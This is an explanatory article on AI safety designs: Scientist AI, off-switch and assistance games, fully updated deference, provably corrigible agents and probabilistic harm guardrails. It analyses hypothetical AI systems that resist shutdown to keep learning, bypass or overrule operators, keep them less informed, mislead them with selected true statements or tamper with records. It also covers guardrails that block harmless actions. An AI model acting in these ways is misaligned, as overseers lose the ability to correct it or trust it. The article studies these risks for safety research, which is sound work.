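Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the Predictor has to be neutral. The Explainer can produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the Predictor evaluates them impartially. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can benefit from the advice of a powerful prover it has no reason to trust.

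If the Predictor were perfect, a bad suggestion from the Explainer would only waste time, because by the rules of probability, averaging over whether a hidden statement is true gives the same answer as not considering it. But a real Predictor is an approximation, and its answer may well depend on what the Explainer suggests. If the Explainer never suggests that a poison might be involved, the Predictor can account for one only through its quick first estimate.

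The 2025 design had a similar weakness, in that its search could miss good theories. Bengio and colleagues compared the search to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. However many mountains the searcher finds, there may be others. They suggested giving the system all the theories human scientists have already proposed, so that it at least doesn't miss those.

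### Which parts of agency the design limits

Examples help to separate the three parts of agency in LawZero's account:

| Part | Meaning | Example | In Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordances | The range of actions open to a system | A weighing scale can only show a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code | Limited |
| Goal-directedness | Preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal | A chess engine prefers winning to losing | Limited as far as possible |
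| Intelligence | Acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it | A physicist can work out where a planet will be next year | Developed |

The Predictor has few affordances, since it can only return a probability. If it were perfectly trained, even that probability would be fixed, because the prior and the data determine a single correct answer.

Contradictory questions are an exception. If someone asks what will happen given that the cleaning agent is both harmless and deadly, the condition has a probability of zero, so the correct answer is undefined and any number satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden process inside the network could then choose answers that influence people, so they want the system to detect such questions and refuse to answer them. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for such a process to pursue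 a plan over time.

Goal-directedness is harder to limit because it depends on what the network learns. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. A classifier trained only to match the data has no preference among the categories, but it gains one if its designers give one category double weight in training. Contextualization is meant to stop the Predictor from picking up human goals by imitation. Another requirement, consequence invariance, is meant to ensure that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

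In 2025, Bengio and colleagues claimed that removing any one of the three parts would be enough to prevent most ways of losing control of an AI, but they limited two as a precaution. Fornasiere and colleagues say only that removing one part substantially reduces the risks. This weaker claim is easier to defend because the limits apply to the Predictor, not to what people build around it. If a program repeatedly queries the Predictor for what an agent would do next and then does it, the program and the Predictor together form an agent.

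### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even an accurate, well-calibrated predictor may not report what it has learned about the world. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

Suppose the training data about dead fish come mostly from an inspector who checks a single bend of the river. One network might learn to answer "are the fish dead?" with the probability that the fish are dead, while another might learn to answer with the probability that the inspector will report dead fish. Both fit the inspector's records equally well, and their answers differ only when the inspector is wrong, for example because the fish died around the next bend. The second network might even represent those dead fish internally, because this helps it predict complaints about the smell, and still answer that the fish are fine.

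Scientist AI partly addresses this by separating facts from reports of them. "The fish are dead" and "the inspector reported that the fish are dead" are different statements in the contextualized data, so a user can ask about the fish directly. But the network also has to learn that the first statement is about fish. Bengio and colleagues expect it to do so because the statement must fit measurements, translations, contradictions and reports from many sources. Any other meaning the network gave the statement should fit them less well or take more bits to describe.

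The slower way of answering adds another check. The Explainer has to state the hidden causes it proposes in ordinary language, which people can read, and the Predictor's probabilities for those causes feed into the final answer. If an explanation doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, which training penalizes.

This argument is stronger for claims about dead fish than for claims about intentions. People can count dead fish, so some records will state the number directly. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable. A network has to learn about these from what people say and do, so it will be harder to distinguish the truth from what a sensible observer would report.

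They acknowledge that they haven't fully solved ELK. The network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words, so they would never appear in an explanation. Some process inside the network might also pursue a goal of its own, explaining most things coherently while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Relying on their 2026 safety theorem, they think training is unlikely to produce such a process because it would take many coordinated errors.

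They do suggest testing the assumptions about meaning by asking the Predictor about the same claim in the factual form and as something a person said, then repeating the question in other words and other languages. Consistent answers would be good evidence that the Predictor can tell truth from hearsay, but it could still know things that it never reports.

### No drive to run the experiment

A scientist who thought there was a 10% chance of killing a river's fish would probably want to test the cleaning chemical on a few of them first, and so would an agent that maximises expected value. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before and a test would reveal for certain which theory is true. If it is τ1, the agent flushes and gets 10. If it is τ2, flushing would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34 on average, so the agent leaves the valves shut and gets 0. The expected value with the test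 is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Flushing straight away is worth 5.6, so the agent would give up as much as 3.4 of its payoff to run the test.

When two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Predictor "rests in that ambiguity" and averages over both, as Fornasiere and colleagues explain in a footnote. It has no payoffs, so it has no incentive to intervene in the world to test which theory is true.

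This removes one reason for an AI to seek power. An agent that values information may also value having access to laboratories, or keeping an experiment running after people have decided to stop it. But valuing information also leads the machine in an assistance game to ask its operator a question. The Predictor never asks, so its estimate will stay at 0.1 unless someone else tests the cleaning agent. A cautious guardrail that relied on this estimate might block a harmless flush indefinitely.

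Bengio and colleagues leave the search for information to people or to a *scaffold*, which is ordinary code that calls the Predictor and other tools. The scaffold might query the Predictor for the probability that the fish will die in the river if they survive a particular test, and use the results to work out which test would be most informative. It may also search databases or run simulations to improve the answer to the current question, but any new document must go through contextualization first. The complete system could then seek information by following rules that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of scaffolds that act as agents to future work.

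### What exists so far

Nobody has yet published a working version of the whole pipeline. It still lacks an algorithm for contextualization, which would have to classify an enormous number of sentences as either measurements or only claims. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional mistakes and suggest checking data quality and making the system's answers more cautious.

Research on inferring theories has made more progress. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited studies in which GFlowNets and similar methods generated causal models roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Each of these theories covered one subject and was short enough for a network much smaller than those of leading AI systems. It is not yet known whether the methods will work for theories about the world in general. The proofs about accuracy don't settle this, because they assume enough data and computing power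 without establishing how much is needed.

Research on other networks gives some reason for optimism. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) trained small networks, built like language models, on strings of symbols generated by miniature causal models, each with one cause and two effects. The networks learned to track evidence about the cause in a Bayesian way, using a mechanism that carried over from one context to another. The Predictor needs to do this kind of inference about everything people write about, while these causal models had only three yes-or-no variables.

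Bengio and colleagues want to train the Predictor from scratch, so that it doesn't inherit an existing language model's tendency to imitate people. In 2025, their short-term plan was to fine-tune an existing model as a guardrail, which would be quicker but offer weaker assurances. The 2026 paper also suggests fine-tuning a language model on contextualized data to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. This would be a useful test, and much cheaper than building the full system.

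In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that work on the system was under way and that they were evaluating each component at increasing scales. In late November, LawZero's research page included an experiment in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model might use similar signals to tell whether it is in training, but the experiment doesn't test contextualization, the Explainer or the Predictor. Be Giant was still describing Scientist AI as under construction in November.

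## Deferring to people when unsure of their objectives

In an assistance game, the water-plant machine asks its operator a question when the answer is worth the interruption. It is harder to be sure that it will let the operator stop it. A machine that can open valves may also be able to disable a stop button or lock the control room. If its objective were fixed, it would have a reason to do so, as Russell's coffee robot does. Russell and his colleagues argue that a machine unsure of the objective has a reason to *defer*, or let a human approve, correct or stop an action instead of acting on its own estimate.

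### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff:

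| Robot's move | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the robot's other options. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than the other options.

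The proof is short. A robot that acts at once gets U whether it is good or bad. A robot that waits gets U when it is positive and 0 when it is negative, so it avoids all the losses and keeps all the gains. Compared with acting at once, waiting gains

P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

which is the chance that the action is harmful times the average harm when it is. Compared with switching itself off, waiting gains P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. Neither can be negative. This is closely related to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The human's veto tells the robot whether U is negative, at no cost.

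At the water plant, suppose the operator knows θ and has the same beliefs about the cleaning agent as the machine. As before, flushing is worth 10 to θA, who cares only about output, and −1 on average to θB, who also cares about the fish. So θA approves the flush and θB vetoes it:

- acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5.6
- waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0

The machine therefore waits. The chance that the fish die falls from 10% to 6%, because only θA lets the flush go ahead.

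This works only because the operator's choice depends on what the flush is worth to her. If she pressed the button at random half the time, waiting would be worth 2.8 and the machine would do better to bypass her. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ran into this difficulty in *Corrigibility* with a different design, an agent that gets a separate reward for shutting down when someone presses its button. The agent has a reason to prevent the press if the reward is too small, and to cause one, perhaps by behaving alarmingly, if it is too large. Their best fix was to set the reward so that the agent was indifferent to whether the button was pressed, whereas the robot in the off-switch game prefers to leave the switch working.

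### Confident machines and fallible operators

That preference can be very weak. Let p be the probability of θA (in the earlier example of watching the outlets, it was the probability of θB). Acting at once is worth 10p − (1 − p) and waiting is worth 10p, so the machine gains 1 − p by waiting if p is above 1/11. Below that, the machine wouldn't flush on its own estimate anyway. The gain is 0.4 at p = 0.6 and 0.05 at p = 0.95, and it approaches zero as the machine becomes certain of θA.

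A small gain doesn't matter if the operator never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever type she is. Waiting is then worth 10p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)ε, and it beats acting at once only if

ε(9p + 1) < 1 − p

| Probability of θA | Highest error rate at which the machine still waits |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.25% |
| 0.80 | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% |

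The more the machine learns about its operator's objectives, the more reliable she has to be for it to keep deferring to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to a human who might get it wrong. They consider this acceptable in some cases. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

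They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure of U and the human's decision depends strongly on it. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random.

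A constant error rate is a harsher assumption than that paper's model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, θA would wrongly veto a flush worth 10 about once in 22,000 times, though θB would wrongly approve a flush worth −1 about 27% of the time. The machine would then keep waiting until p passed 99.9%. Whether real operators make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher is an empirical question, and people who approve hundreds of routine requests may well make careless mistakes about important ones too.

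The machine also accepts more operator error when it expects a wrong decision to do more harm. If it knew that the cleaning agent would kill the fish, flushing would mean a loss of 100 under θB. Even at p = 0.95, it would then wait for an operator who was wrong up to about 34% of the time. In the original example, it accepts much less error because a 10% chance of disaster averages out to a loss of only 1.

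Designers might try to keep the machine less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy signal of what the human wants. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the human got the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that ignores what it knows about people will often propose the wrong one.

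### Fully updated deference

If deference depends on uncertainty, it may disappear as the machine learns. Soares and colleagues gave an early version of this objection. In their example, an AI must maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The programmers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling the AI that they are dissatisfied. The AI has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty about the details of its objective does not make it defer, because the programmers' mistake was in how they told it to work the objective out.

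Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops the argument, which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the institute, has defended it against Russell. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips and gives the other two theories equal probability.

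Suppose the AI would score 100 if it knew which of the two theories was right and acted on it, and 50 if it made half of each. If it shut down, people would score 60 on their own, because they are less efficient but know what they want. Shutting down is therefore better than acting on its current beliefs. But the AI could score close to 100 if it avoided being shut down, studied people until it knew which theory was right, and then acted on that theory.

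An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. The off-switch game leaves this option out because it ends after one decision, so a robot that waits for permission gives up no later opportunities.

One possible remedy is to make the AI believe that it can't learn any more by watching people. Arbital points out that this undermines the reason for deferring. The AI defers because it thinks people's behaviour depends on the right objective, which means it can learn about that objective by watching them. If its uncertainty really can't be resolved, it will act on the average of its remaining theories, as any assistance-game robot does once it expects no more information.

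Russell replied to Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He said the argument ends with an AI that is completely certain of a terrible objective, which could happen only if its prior ruled out the true one. With a better prior, the AI would converge on what people want. An AI that is sure of the right objective doesn't need to defer, because it will do what its users would have told it to. Russell added that even an AI with a slightly wrong objective, which gave people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, would probably do far better for them than they would on their own.

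He also questioned whether the AI would resist shutdown to keep observing. Staying on to observe is an action like any other, so an AI that isn't sure people will allow it should announce its plan and wait. People might object because the AI is using scarce resources, for instance, or blocking a railway line.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would then leave the AI with an average estimate of human values that is far from the real ones. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does what people want, but even that AI wouldn't let anyone edit the rule, so if the programmers had left out a line, they couldn't add it later.

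According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement comes down to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* notes that Russell's book partly addresses this by asking designers to ensure that the AI's hypotheses include the truth, and to let the AI add features of the world that it hadn't considered. If they succeed, the loss of deference may be harmless, but if they fail, more observation won't necessarily help, because Bayes' rule can't raise a hypothesis's probability from zero.

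Russell's 99.9% figure is less reassuring than it seems because it measures error by how much utility people lose, and so assumes that the loss is small. Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that a powerful optimiser with a nearly correct objective will produce a nearly ideal outcome.

Both sides can accept that a machine sure of its objective has no reason to let people overrule it in case that objective is wrong. Uncertainty about what people want can make a machine accept correction while it is learning, but only of mistakes that its prior treats as possible.

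### When the machine knows more than the operator

So far, the operator and the machine have had the same beliefs about the cleaning agent. Suppose the machine has analysed it and knows that it breaks down harmlessly (theory τ1), while the operator still thinks there is a 10% chance that it will kill the fish. Flushing is worth 10 to either type of operator, so acting at once is worth 10. If the machine waits, θA approves the flush, but θB vetoes it, though she would have wanted it if she had known the agent was harmless. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine does better by bypassing the operator, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same payoff.

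Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study games like this, in which the human and the AI may each know something the other doesn't. In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has written is for the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

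| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which the user then approves only if her system can run it. This is the best they can do, so an assistant that maximises their shared payoff will sometimes run code without asking her.

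Part of the benefit comes from her being able to infer, when the assistant asks, that it has the newer code. The same would happen at the water plant if the machine always found out which theory was true and the operator knew this. It would then be best for the machine to flush without asking under τ1 and to ask only under τ2. θB would infer from a request that the fish were going to die, and she would refuse. This is worth 9.6 on average, compared with 6 if the machine always asked without explaining why.

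Garber and colleagues prove that an AI with no relevant information that the human lacks can always defer without loss. An AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. However, deference does not increase steadily as the human learns more.

They show this with another version of the file-deletion game, in which the user's system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If she can see only the first digit, the assistant does best by asking her about both types of code. If she can see the whole number, it does best by running one type immediately and asking only about the other. The type it asks about works on version 1.1 but crashes the computer on version 1.0, so she can use the extra digit to decide whether to approve it. To do so, she must know which type of code she is approving, and she can tell because the assistant asks only about the risky type. The average payoff rises from 1 to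 4/3, and the assistant asks less often.

The paper proves that several other changes can also reduce deference:

- giving the AI less information
- letting the AI send more kinds of message before it acts
- letting the human send fewer kinds of message

If a human and an AI both play optimally, more information or communication never lowers the best payoff they can achieve together. But if the human doesn't consider what the AI's request implies, giving her more information can lower the payoff, so the AI might have a reason to keep her less informed.

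If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, at least one optimal policy has it always defer. At the plant, the machine could tell the operator that the cleaning agent is harmless, and either type of operator would approve. In practice, the operator would have to understand the evidence and believe the machine, and she might not be able to tell whether it knows the chemistry or is confidently mistaken.

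These policies maximise the human's payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that they may still be a concern because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, including, perhaps, their wish to stay in control. The examples are limited because each lasts for one round and asking carries no penalty. The researchers also don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed games. But powerful AI systems are likely to know many things that their users don't, so the original game's assumption of a fully informed human will often be wrong.

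### How far a veto counts as free information

The theorem also makes assumptions about the machine. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines the comparison between a veto and free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved the result about free information in 1967, and it applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

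An AI might not maximize expected utility or update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some decision theories allow an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people seem to do. Such an agent can prefer not to learn something because the evidence might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic AI would have to approximate it and might know that its updates could go wrong. Neth argues that even a small chance of a wrong update creates some situation in which the AI should refuse free information.

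This part of the critique shows that the guarantee has exceptions, but not that refusals would be common. Designers could also build expected-utility maximisers. Neth accepts this as a reasonable response, but sees a real drawback if the AI then can't share its users' attitudes to risk.

Misleading signals from people are harder to eliminate by design. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, waiting for her approval is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But she might mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

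Rob still gains nothing by ignoring what Alice says before he decides. Good's theorem still applies to listening but not to deferring, which also takes away Rob's option to book after Alice refuses. If ε is 2% and Alice says no, there is still about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking is then worth about 0.16 × 45 + 0.84 × (−5), or roughly 3, so Rob would book it anyway. Neth concludes that an AI can value learning from people and still overrule them.

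Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error weakens the incentive to defer. Neth adds that once people make mistakes, whether the AI defers depends on its prior over what they want. That prior may be just as hard to specify as the right reward function, and the off-switch game was supposed to help because nobody can specify that function.

The hotel example is mild because Alice can lose at most 10. A machine that thought it might be about to do something terrible would tolerate many more errors, as with the fish. The danger is a machine whose prior makes a terrible action look harmless. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If the AI is confident that people won't mind, it may go ahead without asking.

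Neth presents a dilemma for provably beneficial AI. Strong assumptions make it possible to prove that a machine will defer to people, but real machines and people may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions cover more cases but don't guarantee deference. Neth leaves open that researchers may find assumptions in between.

### Ranking deference above the task

Designers could also reward deference directly, however certain the machine is. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five objectives in order of priority:

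1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these objectives, with weights so different that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait. Suppose waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, with a weight of 1, while the payoff at the water plant has a weight of 0.001. If the machine privately knows that the cleaning agent is harmless, flushing without permission would gain it 4 × 0.001 = 0.004 but lose it 2, because its score for waiting would fall from +1 to −1. It therefore waits, even if it is certain that the operator is θA and she often makes mistakes.

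Nayebi uses the definition of a *corrigible* agent from Soares and colleagues. Such an agent shuts down when asked, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing of its shutdown button, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal objective. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all these conditions. Nayebi proves that, in a single round of the game, the five objectives meet every condition except the one on successors, which can't be tested in a single round. The proof also covers cases where the human and the AI have different information.

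In practice, the agent would have to learn to measure these objectives from data and would make mistakes. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the probability of acting without approval, lying or taking an irreversible step is at most Cε. Here ε combines the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning, and C is smaller when the weights are further apart.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many rounds and create copies of themselves, but the conditions are very restrictive and the result is little help with an agent that plans a project over weeks. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Bₘₐₓγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and Bₘₐₓ is the largest total score possible in one round. The margin for avoiding irreversible actions is always less than the weight on that objective, and Bₘₐₓ is more than four times that weight. The requirement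 can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent must value a reward one round away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each additional round.

Soares and colleagues raised an earlier objection to this kind of design, warning that an agent penalized for deception but still with a reason to deceive will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. Nayebi's truthfulness score checks whether each sentence is true, so an agent could mislead its operator by choosing which true sentences to tell her. Nayebi considers accurate measurement the main remaining problem, and notes that current tests of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but not for agents that use tools for hours.

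An attacker might also overwrite the five objectives. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine, for every modified agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate them. Checking its behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, however.

Even if all this works, the outcome depends on the person giving approval. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and that a beneficial agent need not be corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer, who stops the agent whenever her evidence suggests that stopping is better. An operator who has to approve every action may not stay vigilant for long. At the water plant, an operator who cares only about output can be vigilant by her own standards and still approve a flush that has a 10% chance of killing the fish.

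## Refusing risky actions when unsure how the world works

A guardrail could block the flush even if the operator wanted it. It doesn't need to know what she cares about, because it works from P(τ), the probabilities of the competing theories about the cleaning agent. The check has four steps:

1. An AI proposes an action, such as flushing the reservoir.
2. Each theory gives a probability that the action will cause harm. If harm means dead fish, τ1 gives 0 and τ2 gives 1.
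3. The guardrail combines these probabilities into one estimate, taking into account how plausible each theory is.
4. If the estimate is above a threshold that people set in advance, the guardrail blocks the action.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues added that the guardrail should consider different readings of its instructions. For example, "Don't damage the river" might cover insects as well as fish. They also want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, since a more capable agent could find ways around it.

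Companies already test AI systems before releasing them. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls such tests "spot checks" because companies use a few special cases to judge a system in general. A guardrail runs while the system is in use and only has to check one action at a time.

### Averaging or trusting the most cautious theory

One way to combine the theories is to average them, which again gives 0.10 at the water plant. Another is to use the most cautious theory that is still plausible, τ2, which gives 1. Both values exceed the threshold of 0.05, so the guardrail refuses the flush.

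The two rules can give different results. Suppose further tests in tanks reduce the probability of τ2 to 0.02. The average is now 0.02, so an averaging guardrail allows the flush. If 0.02 still counts as plausible, a cautious guardrail refuses, because its estimate is still 1. This is a *conservative refusal*, in which one sufficiently plausible theory can block an action.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the case for caution by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their risk estimates works like a vote, in which the member who is right may be outnumbered. To be sure of not underestimating the risk, the committee has to use its most worried member's estimate. Real theories differ in plausibility, so a usable rule also has to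 keep far-fetched ones from blocking every action.

The average is still the best estimate of how likely the fish are to die, given the guardrail's information. The cautious rule instead limits the risk as calculated from the true theory. If 100 different cleaning agents each had an independent 2% chance of being deadly, an averaging guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would allow all 100 flushes, and about two would kill the fish. A cautious guardrail would refuse all 100, preventing those two disasters but also blocking about 98 harmless flushes.

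### Two bounds on harm

The true theory is unknown, so nobody can read off the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that a guardrail can sometimes put an upper limit on it anyway. They have one result for independent data and another for dependent data:

| | Independent data | Dependent data |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Independent draws from one fixed distribution | Any sequence, including one that the AI's own actions affect |
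| Theories | A countable set, no two making identical predictions | A countable set, in which duplicates are allowed |
| Prior of the true theory | Above zero | Above zero |
| Theory that sets the limit | The one with the largest posterior × harm | The most cautious one on a shortlist |
| When the limit holds | After some unknown number of observations | At every step, with probability at least 1 − δ |

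Both results start from *true-theory dominance*, meaning that evidence tends to favour the theory that produced it. With independent data, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1, and from some point on it stays ahead of every other theory. The guardrail then picks the theory τ̃ with the largest value of

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

where D is the data and x is the proposed action in its context. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a larger product only by predicting more harm. The harm probability under τ̃ is therefore at least as high as the true one.

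The water plant example shows how cautious this rule can be. Because τ1 predicts no harm, its product is always zero, so the guardrail picks τ2 however improbable it becomes and never allows the flush. If τ1 gave a one in a thousand chance of dead fish, the guardrail would switch to it once τ1 was more than 1,000 times as probable as τ2. Starting from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the switch would take six more tank tests like the earlier one, if the fish survived them all.

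Before there is enough data, the rule can also be too lenient. Suppose τ2 has a posterior of 0.02 and τ1 predicts a 3% chance of dead fish. The product is 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.029 for τ1 and 0.02 for τ2, so the guardrail picks τ1 and allows the flush. If τ2 is true, the fish die. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the true theory doesn't yet have the highest posterior, and the guardrail has no way to check whether it does.

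The data an AI collects as it acts are rarely independent, because what it tries next depends on what it has already seen. The bound for dependent data relies on a weaker guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues explain this by imagining a share whose price is 1 divided by that posterior. The price doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, people could make money on average by buying the share and waiting to sell at that price.

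At the plant, τ2 began with a prior of 0.2. If it is true, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior will never fall below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The guardrail uses this lower bound to draw up its shortlist. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays on the shortlist with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm probability on the shortlist is then a valid upper limit on the true probability of harm.

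With α just below 0.01, τ2 is on the shortlist when its posterior is 0.02, so the guardrail refuses the flush even though τ1 predicts no harm. If more tests reduced τ2's posterior to 0.005, it would drop off the shortlist and the guardrail would allow the flush.

To choose α, however, designers need at least a lower limit on the true theory's prior. Scientist AI's prior halves with every extra bit needed to state a theory, so a true theory that is 100 bits longer than a rival is initially about 10³⁰ times less probable. Setting α low enough to keep such a theory could add a huge number of strange theories to the shortlist, one of which may well predict disaster. The shortlist is also much harder to compute than the posterior. Bengio and colleagues suggest using partial theories instead, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong without explaining everything else.

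The true theory must also have a prior probability above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, argues that nobody can check this independently for a system used in open-ended settings.

A cautious guardrail may be able to protect the records it learns from. Suppose that harm means fish dying under one theory, and the inspector recording dead fish under another. As long as the inspector's records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so evidence can't favour the first. But if α is small enough, both will probably be on the shortlist. If tampering with the records is also harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. Once an attempt has succeeded, it might be too late, because the false records would be evidence for the second theory.

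### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. There were ten arms, each with ten random yes-or-no features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that were on a hidden list, and each payout also included random noise. The theories were the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, which the agent initially treated as equally likely.

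If a reward went above a certain limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the limit at about the average reward that the best arm could be expected to have, so an arm with that average exploded half the time. This was their model of a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasted up to 25 steps, and it also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes with different thresholds and compared four guardrails:

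| Guardrail | How it estimated harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | Used the true theory | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Averaging | Averaged over the posterior | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Posterior × harm | Used the theory with the largest product | Very conservative |
| Shortlist | Used the most cautious theory on the shortlist | Few deaths and little reward when α was near 0, many deaths when it was near 1 |

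Even the guardrail that used the true theory failed at a threshold of 0.1, because the agent could take a permitted risk repeatedly. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93% chance of being blown up.

For intermediate values of α, the shortlist guardrail performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. The theorem gives no guarantee at those values. With 1,024 equally likely theories, it gives 95% confidence only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Guardrails with α close to 0 rejected almost every action.

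The researchers also checked how often the shortlist estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly with the safer arms. When an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

So the experiment shows that caution can prevent deaths but greatly reduces reward. It doesn't show that the cautious rules are better than averaging. The rules also had two advantages that a guardrail for a general-purpose AI would lack. The true theory was always one of the 1,024, and the set was small enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly.

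### An agent that assumes the worst

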